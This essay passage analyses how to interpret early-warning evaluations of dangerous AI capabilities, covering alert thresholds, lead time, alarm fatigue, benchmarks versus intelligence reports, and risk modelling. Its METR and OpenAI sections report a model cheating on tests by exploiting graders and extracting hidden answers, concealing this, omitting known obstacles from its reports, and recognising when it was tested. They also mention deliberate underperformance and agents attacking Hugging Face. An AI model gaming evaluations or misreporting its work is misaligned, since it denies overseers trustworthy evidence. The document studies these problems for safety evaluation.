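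Most real cases fall between the two columns. Suppose that after the first test triggers an alert, the second also does so for 90% of dangerous checkpoints and 60% of harmless ones. The second alert then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and it raises the probability from 17% to 24% instead of 46%. The analyst will seldom know these figures exactly, but she can ask what the two tests have in common and request a third that shares as little as possible with them. In the hospital case, that would mean rerunning the contractor's trial on newer software.

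Repetition is harder to spot when a finding passes through several organizations. A contractor's finding may reach a government office directly, then again in a memo from an agency that read the report, and again in a newspaper. Unless each report identifies where its evidence came from, an official may count three independent sources and be far too confident in the finding.

Negative test results are evidence too, and a system that forwards only alerts will mislead the people who read them. If each test has a 20% false-alarm rate, a harmless checkpoint put through ten independent tests has an 89% chance of triggering at least one alert. If only one of three such tests triggers an alert, the two negative results lower the probability that the model is dangerous to about 1%, well below the starting estimate. That holds only if the negative tests would have caught 80% of dangerous models, which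 is often doubtful. Still, a clearinghouse that receives a worrying result needs to ask what other tests the finder ran.

### How sure is sure enough

A 17% chance of danger is not a reason to act or to wait until someone considers the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the developer acts and the model turns out to be harmless, the developer pays the cost of a false alarm, perhaps a delayed launch. If the developer does nothing and the model is dangerous, the result is the cost of a miss. Both costs are measured against having made the right choice. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(miss). Acting is worthwhile when doing nothing would cost more on average:

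p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The developer in the example should not act on the 5% prior alone, but should act after a single alert raises the probability to 17%, even though it will be wrong about five times in six. A manager who waits until danger is more likely than not is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

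All these inputs are guesses. Nobody has a large set of checkpoints, with the dangerous ones marked, from which to calculate a base rate or a hit rate. Estimates of the consequences are no more reliable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a field without stable scientific consensus. Experience may not improve the numbers much, since some of the harms could be irreversible and leave little chance to learn from accidents. People can also choose a prior to get the answer they want. After one alert, a prior of 1% gives a posterior of about 4%, and a prior of 10% gives about 31%.

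The objection is right about the percentages, since a developer who published "17%" as a model's measured risk would be claiming knowledge it doesn't have. But the decision is less sensitive to the guesses than the percentages are. With a prior of 5%, one alert is enough to justify a response whenever a miss is at least 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who puts that ratio at 10 and someone who puts it at 1,000 can agree to respond. With the ratio fixed at 10, a single alert changes the decision for any prior between about 2.4% and 9.1%. One alert is not enough below that range, and above it the developer should already be taking precautions.

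Colleagues can also use the arithmetic to find where they disagree. Two people who argue over whether to delay a launch may find that they agree on how bad each possible mistake would be and differ only on whether the second alert repeats the first, which a further test could settle. A repeated alert adds nothing, whatever the prior and however bad each mistake would be.

The threshold for acting also depends on the response being considered. If a miss would be a thousand times as bad as a weekend of extra testing, the testing is worthwhile when the probability of a dangerous capability is about 0.1%. Cancelling a release might need a probability of 20% or more. These thresholds put numbers on Ansoff and Wohlstetter's advice to match the response to the strength of the evidence. One weak alert should nearly always prompt a closer look, but only sometimes a delay.

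### How far ahead the alarm must be set

Even a correct warning backed by strong evidence can come too late. The lead time has to cover everything that happens from when a model becomes worrying until the safeguards are working.

Suppose that capability doubles every 4 months, the developer runs its tests every 3 months, and safeguards take 2 months to prepare. In the worst case, a test finds the model just below the alert threshold, and the model crosses it the next day. Nobody will know for 3 months, and the safeguards will take another 2. Capability goes on growing for all 5 months, which is 1.25 doubling times, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. For the safeguards to be ready when the model reaches the critical threshold, the alert threshold can be no higher than 1 ÷ 2.4 of the critical level, or about 42%. In general:

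alert threshold ÷ critical threshold = 2^(−(testing interval + time to prepare safeguards) ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every 7 months instead, the answer is about 61%.

| Testing and preparation | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 2 months | 42% | 61% |
| Tests every month, safeguards take 2 months | 59% | 74% |
| Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 6 months | 21% | 41% |

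These percentages need a scale on which doubling is meaningful, and one candidate is the length of task that a model can complete alone. If the critical level were a cyberattack that takes a skilled person 40 hours, the warning would have to trigger when a model could complete tasks of about 17 hours with the faster doubling, or 24 hours with the slower. The calculation should also include the time staff spend interpreting the results. An extra month of deliberation lowers the threshold for the faster doubling from 42% to 35% of the critical level.

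A warning threshold low enough to give developers time to respond will trigger for many models that are far from dangerous. Developers can set a higher threshold, and get fewer early alarms, if they test more often or prepare the safeguards in advance.

The calculation assumes smooth growth. Doubling times describe an average over many models, while a single developer's models improve in steps, as each training run finishes. With the alert threshold at 42%, a step that multiplies capability by more than about 2.4 can take a model from just below the alert threshold to beyond the critical one, triggering both alarms at once. At 61%, a factor of about 1.6 is enough. More frequent testing helps only if there is an intermediate version to test. Capability can also jump without new training, as GPT-3's did when researchers prompted it to reason step by step. The developer's main protection against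 such jumps is being ready to hold a model back until the safeguards exist.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, contained most of this reasoning. The company defined critical capability levels, its name for critical thresholds, and planned a set of "early warning evaluations" for each. If a model met a set's "pass" condition, that would indicate it might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

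The company aimed to repeat the tests with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training. Effective compute combines a model's size, its data, the computing power used and improvements in method. The company roughly estimates that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Tying tests to compute has an advantage over tying them to a calendar, because the next test comes sooner when training speeds up.

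The safety buffer equalled one testing interval. The company wanted tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. This buffer covered the gap between tests but left no time to prepare safeguards. If a model passed the tests before the safeguards were ready, the company said it "would put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps, such as more precise tests, to keep the model from reaching a critical level without safeguards.

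A credible promise to stop allows a higher alert threshold. A developer who will certainly pause can leave the 2 months of preparation out of the lead-time calculation and set the threshold at 59% of the critical level instead of 42%. If the promise becomes less credible, the developer should lower the threshold.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) weakened the promise. The pass condition became an "alert threshold", the fixed testing intervals became an intention to test "regularly", and the response to an alert now "may involve" a hold. The company added that it might test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress was shrinking the safety buffer. According to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 extended safety reviews in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models that had reached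 the advanced levels for automating AI research.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, apart from some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Lighter checks on later versions of the model show whether it needs another full assessment. The alert thresholds are now "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, and they may draw on expert judgement and other information as well as test scores. Nobody can convert "marginally" into a percentage, because the company describes its critical levels in words. But a margin that sounds small is hard to reconcile with the 42% in the example, unless the company tests very often or already has its safeguards prepared. For misuse risks, the framework requires deployment safeguards only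 for external release, not for internal use or further training.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical levels and mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. Reaching a tracked level means that this smaller danger is already present, unlike reaching an alert threshold, which signals that a larger danger is approaching. It may well also be a sign that the critical level is getting closer, but the company calls for safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm.

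It is also unclear how early the tests would trigger. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on the company's test suite, the speaker said that the tests should trigger some time before a capability becomes critical, but that the existing ones were not at the point where radical action would be justified. Developing tests "at threshold" would take more work. A developer with only the existing tests can tell when to start worrying, but has much less evidence for deciding whether a capability has become critical.

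Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattack capability but not the critical level. The same was true of its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, although the new model was more capable. Reaching the alert threshold a second time gave no new information, so the company's staff had to find another way to judge how far the new model was from the critical level.

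The framework lets the company update an alert threshold if a model that has set off the alert is still far from the critical level, so that the buffer stays appropriate. This is sensible if the original threshold was badly placed, but a company under pressure to release would also want to do it, and an outsider would have trouble telling which reason was behind the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar complaint about revisions across the industry, some of which weakened commitments without a clear justification.

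In this case, the early alerts look reasonable in hindsight, though someone who reviewed the alert in February and found the model still short of the critical level might easily have called it a false alarm. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reported that by the end of September 2026, Google was limiting its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to trusted cybersecurity partners because of its cyber capabilities. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi noted that Google could not rule out various thresholds in its safety summary.

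### How testing regimes miss rising danger

Google DeepMind's buffer works only if the tests detect when a model has crossed the alert threshold. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests are imperfect.

One model places AI systems and the tests for them on a single scale of danger. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level of danger the tests have detected. A test never detects more danger than the system has, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Each part of the scale also has a sensitivity, which measures how good the tests are at detecting that level of danger. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance that the tests have detected a system a distance d past a threshold is 1 − e^(−k × d), where e is about 2.718. This chance is zero when the system crosses the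 threshold and rises as the system becomes more dangerous.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a danger threshold at 5. They compare a strong set of tests with a weak one that is a quarter as sensitive, and their results correspond to k = 2 and k = 0.5. If danger rises by one unit per period, the strong tests detect the crossing after half a period on average, and the weak ones after a period and a half. The weak tests have slightly less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing, which is lower than one might expect. Bova and colleagues attribute this to consistency, since even weak tests get many chances to detect the crossing if they cover the whole scale.

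The results get much worse when the tests don't cover higher levels of danger. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 for all danger above level 6, perhaps because harder tests were too expensive to build, the weak regime's chance of missing the crossing rises from 10% to 40%. The strong regime still misses only about 10% of the time, because it has one well-tested unit between the threshold and the drop in sensitivity. If the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range, both regimes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. A developer may therefore get good results from its tests for years and still have little ability to detect danger at the level that matters.

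If every test is above the threshold, evaluators may eventually detect the crossing, but they will have seen no upward trend beforehand and will have prepared nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe danger. They also point out that starting late costs more, because evaluators must build the tests faster and with less idea of where to aim them.

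By the same formula, if the alert threshold is set at level 3, two units below the danger threshold, the strong tests have a 98% chance of having triggered an alert by the time a system reaches level 5, but the weak tests have only a 63% chance. A wide buffer therefore does not make up for a lack of sensitive tests. The lead-time calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that every crossing shows up at the next test.

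Bova and colleagues discuss two reasons to expect sensitivity to fall as danger rises. Competition leaves developers less time and money to build difficult tests, and more capable models may deliberately underperform. They also consider that danger might stay low for a long time while general capability improves, then climb steeply. Forecasts based on the flat period would predict the climb much too late.

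These numbers are all illustrative, because Bova and colleagues concluded that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer from published results. Danger also probably doesn't lie on a single scale, since moderate skill at both hacking and evading monitors may be worse than a high level of either. The model is useful for understanding how a testing regime can be late, but it leaves out false positives, so it can't be used to decide how many false alarms a developer should accept to get earlier warnings.

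### What repeated false alarms cost

The cost rule leads to frequent alarms when misses would be very harmful, and most of those alarms will be false. In the example, 190 of the 230 alerts came from harmless checkpoints. If people start ignoring alerts after the first hundred, or disconnect the alarm as in Schelling's list, the alarms no longer prevent misses.

Laboratory evidence suggests that this worry is justified. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people working on a task with alarms of differing reliability. About nine in ten people responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them. Staff who treated the developer's indicator this way would respond to about one alert in six, the share that are real. Under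 the cost rule, they should respond to every alert, and they cannot tell which ones are real.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were between 12% and 29% higher in areas where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher. This is consistent with people having learned to ignore warnings, although the study measured casualties, not beliefs. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) studied coastal residents who were ordered to evacuate for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996, the first of which largely spared them. The false alarm had little effect on whether they left the second time.

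One plausible explanation for the difference is that residents under a hurricane warning can see the storm and know why it might turn, so they can tell that the warning was sensible even if the storm misses them. People who hear a siren get no such explanation. If this explanation is right, an alert about an AI model should include the evidence and a stated probability. A manager who was told that a model was dangerous has reason to feel deceived when it proves harmless, but one who was told there was "about one chance in six" does not.

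A safety team at an AI developer differs from both groups because it is small, it hears the same alarms repeatedly, and each response may delay a product that colleagues want to release. These differences probably make fatigue more likely than among coastal residents, though none of these studies tested people in that position.

The cost rule can count lost attention as part of the harm of a false alarm. If this raises that harm from a tenth of the harm of a miss to a fifth, the probability needed to justify acting rises from 9% to about 17%, which a single alert only just meets. At a quarter, the threshold is 20%, and the developer should wait for a second independent alert. Fatigue is therefore a reason to reserve disruptive responses for stronger evidence. It is a much weaker reason to ignore single alerts, because two days of retesting by the safety team demands little patience from anyone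 else.

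## What a benchmark result proves compared with an intelligence report

A manager who is told there is "about one chance in six" that a model is dangerous will want to know the evidence for that estimate. Suppose she receives two documents about the hospital model. One gives its score on a cybersecurity benchmark, where it completed 62% of the tasks. The other is a memo from a government interviewer, who writes that an engineer at the company has seen the model use other people's logins several times, and that his team no longer remarks on it. The benchmark score is exact but may have little to do with hospitals. The memo describes the behaviour she is worried about, but it relies on one engineer's account.

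The memo is an intelligence report, an analyst's account of what informants, intercepted messages, documents or observation have revealed about something its owner does not disclose. The two documents differ in most of the ways that affect how far each can be trusted.

| | Benchmark result | Intelligence report |
|---|---|---|
| How people obtain it | Testers give the model fixed tasks and score its answers | An officer gathers it from informants, intercepts, documents or observation |
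| Whether others can repeat it | Yes, if they have the same model version, tasks and settings | Rarely, though another source may confirm it |
| Who controls the source | Usually the developer, who grants access to the model and may review what testers publish | The informant and the agency that runs him, or sometimes the adversary |
| How its authors state uncertainty | A statistical margin around the score | A standard phrase for likelihood, and a separate level of confidence |
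| What it tells about capability | The model can do these tasks under these conditions | Often second-hand and vague about the level of skill |
| What it tells about intent | Nothing directly, though records of the runs may show how the model behaved | What people plan to do with a model, or what a model did when nobody was testing it |

Repeating a test averages out luck but not mistakes in the test's design. If the practice servers run ten-year-old software, four hundred attempts will precisely measure only how well the model attacks software that old. An intelligence analyst instead looks for a second source who saw the same events from elsewhere.

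Benchmark results and intelligence reports can both depend on a source that someone else controls. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies relied heavily on an informant code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed on summaries of his interviews. He later admitted he had made the story up. Nobody has accused an AI developer of anything similar here, but outside evaluators also see only what the developer lets them see. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that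 depended on non-public information, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A later METR study was even more like an intelligence report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The public therefore received a judgement without most of the evidence behind it, as ministers usually do when they read an intelligence summary.

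### Grades for sources and words for odds

Intelligence officers in NATO countries grade reports using the Admiralty code, which gives each one a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the source or the information can't be judged. The two marks are separate because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. If the interviewer has never dealt with the engineer before, the engineer is graded F, and his claim might be graded 3, "possibly true". The claim would move to 1 if the company's login records confirmed it.

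A test score could carry the same two marks. The letter would grade the benchmark, mainly on whether its scores have correctly predicted which models can do the real task. Hardly any benchmark has such a record, so most would get an F as measures of danger, even if they are respected as measures of skill. The number would grade the particular result, with a 1 if another team had reproduced it on its own equipment and a 6 if the developer had published only a percentage.

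To judge a score, a reader has to know what the testers ran. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify a result, including the exact version of the system, its settings, the tools it had, the limit on how much text or computing it could use, the wording of the prompts, and the formula that turned answers into a score. Published results often lack some of these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who complained that evaluators have no standard template to make results comparable between organisations.

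The wording of an intelligence report can mislead readers as badly as a poor source can. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a senior reader at the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

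American intelligence agencies now assign a probability range to each of seven phrases. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "roughly even chance" 45–55%, "likely" 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts state their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the evidence. They may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

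These phrases would serve an AI developer badly on their own. The 17% probability that resulted from a single alert in the earlier example falls under "very unlikely". Many chief executives would take that as permission to launch, although in that example it was enough to justify acting. Warnings about rare disasters need to include the number and the consequences of being wrong along with the phrase.

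The margin of error around a benchmark score usually covers how much the result would vary if testers drew different tasks or ran the model again. It doesn't cover whether the tasks resemble a real attack or whether the testers scored them by the right rule, so it can't substitute for the confidence level in an intelligence report.

### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on the scoring rule. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put an exploit in an intermediate submission to learn about the hidden tests that would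 grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

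Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown where the model's limit lay, so the resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years. The standard method's interval of 5 to 40 hours is much narrower, but all of it lies below the other two estimates. A reader who saw only that interval would not know how much the result depended on the scoring.

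The choice could determine whether a warning is triggered. In the lead-time example, the critical level was a 40-hour attack and the warning threshold was about 17 hours. A model at 11.3 hours would trigger no warning, while a model at 71 hours would already have passed both thresholds.

Neither counting rule works well for early warning. If the model has read the answer, counting the attempt as a success overstates how long it can work unaided, because it has not shown that it can do the long task. But an evaluator worried about hospitals being hacked should not count an exploit as a failure either, because finding and using such flaws is the skill she is looking for. It would be better to record these attempts separately and show them to whoever is assessing the model's hacking ability.

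METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research work, and that it did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An intelligence analyst whose best source proves unreliable also has to rely on her remaining evidence. METR's conclusion was probably sound, but someone grading the evidence would note that some of it came from the company under assessment.

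### The model and the software around it

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model plays through a harness, the software that shows it each position, keeps a record and passes its moves to the game.

GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI staff who had seen it solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%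 to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

This is weak elicitation, a test setup that fails to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI had good reason to look for the cause because the low score was embarrassing. On a dangerous-capability test, a low score allows the launch to go ahead, so far fewer people at the company have a reason to wonder whether the setup is at fault.

Better elicitation does not always produce a single correct score. In September 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gave two scores for OpenAI's next flagship model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. The harness affected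 the score more than reasoning effort did, as Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

ARC Prize reports both scores because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Someone watching for danger also needs both. She has to hold the software fixed to see how fast capability is growing, but she can only judge what an attacker could do from the score with the best setup he could plausibly get, which obviously includes features the provider sells to every customer.

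An official will be misled if she compares scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a startling jump, but the mixed pair would make her think that models had gone from almost total failure to mastery in one generation, when part of the gain came from the harness software.

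### Saturation, contamination and the wrong tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer distinguish them. Astra's results show the effect within a single model. Across six levels of reasoning effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Near the maximum, a model that can barely do the hardest task gets the same score as one that could do a task ten times harder.

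Evaluators respond by adding harder tasks. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Harder tasks make it possible to distinguish between stronger models again, but new scores can be compared with old ones only if someone reruns the older models on the new tasks.

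Contamination raises a benchmark score without any gain in ability. If the questions or solutions appear in the training data, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Security exercises are especially vulnerable because contestants often publish their solutions. Testers look for contamination by comparing a model's results on public tasks with its results on tasks they have kept secret. Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, against an official score of 7.8%. Contamination could explain that gap, but so could the public games being easier.

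In cybersecurity, a contaminated benchmark score may still be a warning. A model that has only memorized how to exploit a certain flaw has not shown that it can find new ones, but it can still use that exploit against any hospital that has not installed the patch.

The hardest fault to correct in a benchmark is a poor match between its tasks and the harm in question. Designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and real work often can't be marked that way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. By METR's standard method, an older OpenAI model had succeeded half the time at tasks of about 11 hours. Naam, in *The Most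 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. METR's new tasks offer some support for this. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

Naam's argument is persuasive about research, where nobody may know for months whether an idea was good. It applies less well to hacking, because an attacker finds out at once whether a login works and can let the model fail a thousand times. OpenAI's internal success rate, a messier measure, is lower than the benchmark scores, but it also doubled in seven months.

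### From a score to an estimate of risk

Even a clean score on well-chosen tasks is not enough for a manager to make a decision. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that a capability exists, and poor guides to how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. To estimate likelihood and harm from a benchmark result, analysts build a risk model. They choose a scenario, divide it into steps, estimate the chance of each step without AI, and then ask experts how a given test result would change those chances.

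Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used a scenario in which a criminal group sends deceptive emails to staff at a large American company, installs malicious software, spreads through the network and steals data or demands a ransom. The expected harm is a product of six quantities:

yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × P(emails work) × P(malware works) × P(group achieves its aims) × damage per attack

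Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. As an invented example, suppose 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, with chances of 40%, 25% and 30% at the three steps. On average, 3 attempts a year would succeed. If each successful attack causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $30 million a year.

Murray and colleagues studied only the malware step, for which professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. They used Cybench as their measure of AI capability. It is a set of 40 security exercises, each rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five tasks, which had taken the fastest teams 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each task, they asked security experts to estimate the chance that a group would succeed in creating the malware if it had access to a model that could solve that task but none harder.

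The researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop. They worked in two groups. For each task, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write an estimate, five to discuss it with their group, and two and a half to revise it. The discussion was meant for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, with no pressure to agree. Afterwards the researchers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

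The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. In the invented example, with everything else unchanged, yearly damage would rise from $30 million to $36–42 million with the models of the time, and to $48–78 million with the more capable model.

Much of that last range came from a disagreement between the two groups. Both had the same information about the model, but after discussing the 42-minute task, members of one group gave estimates between 35% and 45%, while everyone in the other said 27% or 28%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The sceptical group replied that an exercise is a single tidy puzzle, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems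 at once. They added that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Another round of Cybench would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more such exercises would not help, and recommended uplift studies and combinations of tests with unrelated weaknesses.

The experts also doubted the difficulty scale. One lowered his estimate from 45% to 40% between the 42-minute and 123-minute tasks because he thought the longer one was more tedious but needed less creativity. Others raised their estimates partly because the tasks came in ascending order. With so few people and so little time, the percentages are very rough, but the finding that experts can agree on a score and disagree about what it means is much more reliable.

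Later work extended the method to whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate every uncertain quantity at five levels of AI capability. A risk model with 30 uncertain quantities would need 150 estimates from each expert, or 300 with a second round. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated one of them, and language models acted as experts to supply estimates at scale. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, better chances of success and greater damage, so a test of technical skill alone would miss part of it.

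The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts tended to predict less uplift than the humans, with more certainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could identify which ones they dispute.

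Jackson, Murray and colleagues list reasons for caution. One is that most risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose there is an even chance that AI doubles the probability of success at each of three steps. The chance that all three double, multiplying the expected damage by eight, is one in eight if the steps are independent, but one in two if they rise or fall together. Using simulated experts raises a different worry, since a language model would be estimating the danger of systems built like itself.

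No one can check these estimates the way insurers check a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the damage in dollars but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and a developer could use that to decide what to prepare first. Setting a release threshold is harder because it requires an upper limit, and any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total is likely to be too low.

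### Capability and intent

An old rule in military intelligence is to judge an adversary by what he could do, because his intentions are hard to see and may change overnight, while an army takes years to build. Some people want analysts to judge AI the same way. A model's behaviour varies with its instructions and surroundings, and its user may intend anything, but testers can measure what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb in 2023 that follows this reasoning. METR also focused on capability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because it thought limited ability was the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control over current models. It expected the model's own tendencies to matter more as capabilities improve.

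Testers can measure tendencies as well as capabilities. METR's capability tests did so by accident, since the three time horizons differ only because Sol was inclined to cheat. Developers also test for tendencies deliberately. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes November 2026 safety documentation in which OpenAI reports that both new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most such tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A capability score would not have revealed this, and it is useful to know before letting a model write code unsupervised.

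One genuine success at a difficult task proves that a model can do it, but good behaviour in a thousand propensity tests does not prove that the model will behave well elsewhere. METR thinks the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had found with the model's predecessor, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to trust.

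METR took some reassurance from Sol's misconduct. The model cheated and concealed it fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported incidents of its own, so METR thought the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sensible about the model but seems to overrate OpenAI's monitoring, since the company was slow to recognise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, which began about two weeks later.

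Capability should still decide the minimum safeguards, because a positive test result is harder to misjudge for capability than for propensity. Developers have reason to add safeguards when a propensity result is bad, but not yet to remove any when it is good. Capability alone becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model can break into a poorly defended network, a developer can no longer use that ability to decide which model to hold back, and differences in how the models behave become more important.

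For misuse, the intent that matters is people's, and there is no substitute for intelligence reports as evidence of it. A benchmark cannot show that a ransomware group has begun hiring people to run AI models against hospitals, but an informant might. Even if the informant's report were graded only F3, it would be a reason to raise the number of groups in the risk calculation, though the model's benchmark score would not change.

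## What it means when a test finds nothing

Suppose the contractor in the hospital example had run the model against the practice network ten times and it had never broken in. The contractor could truthfully report that result, but a manager preparing a launch would rather hear that the model cannot break in. That is a rule-out claim, and ten failed attempts fall far short of proving it.

### How much ten failures prove

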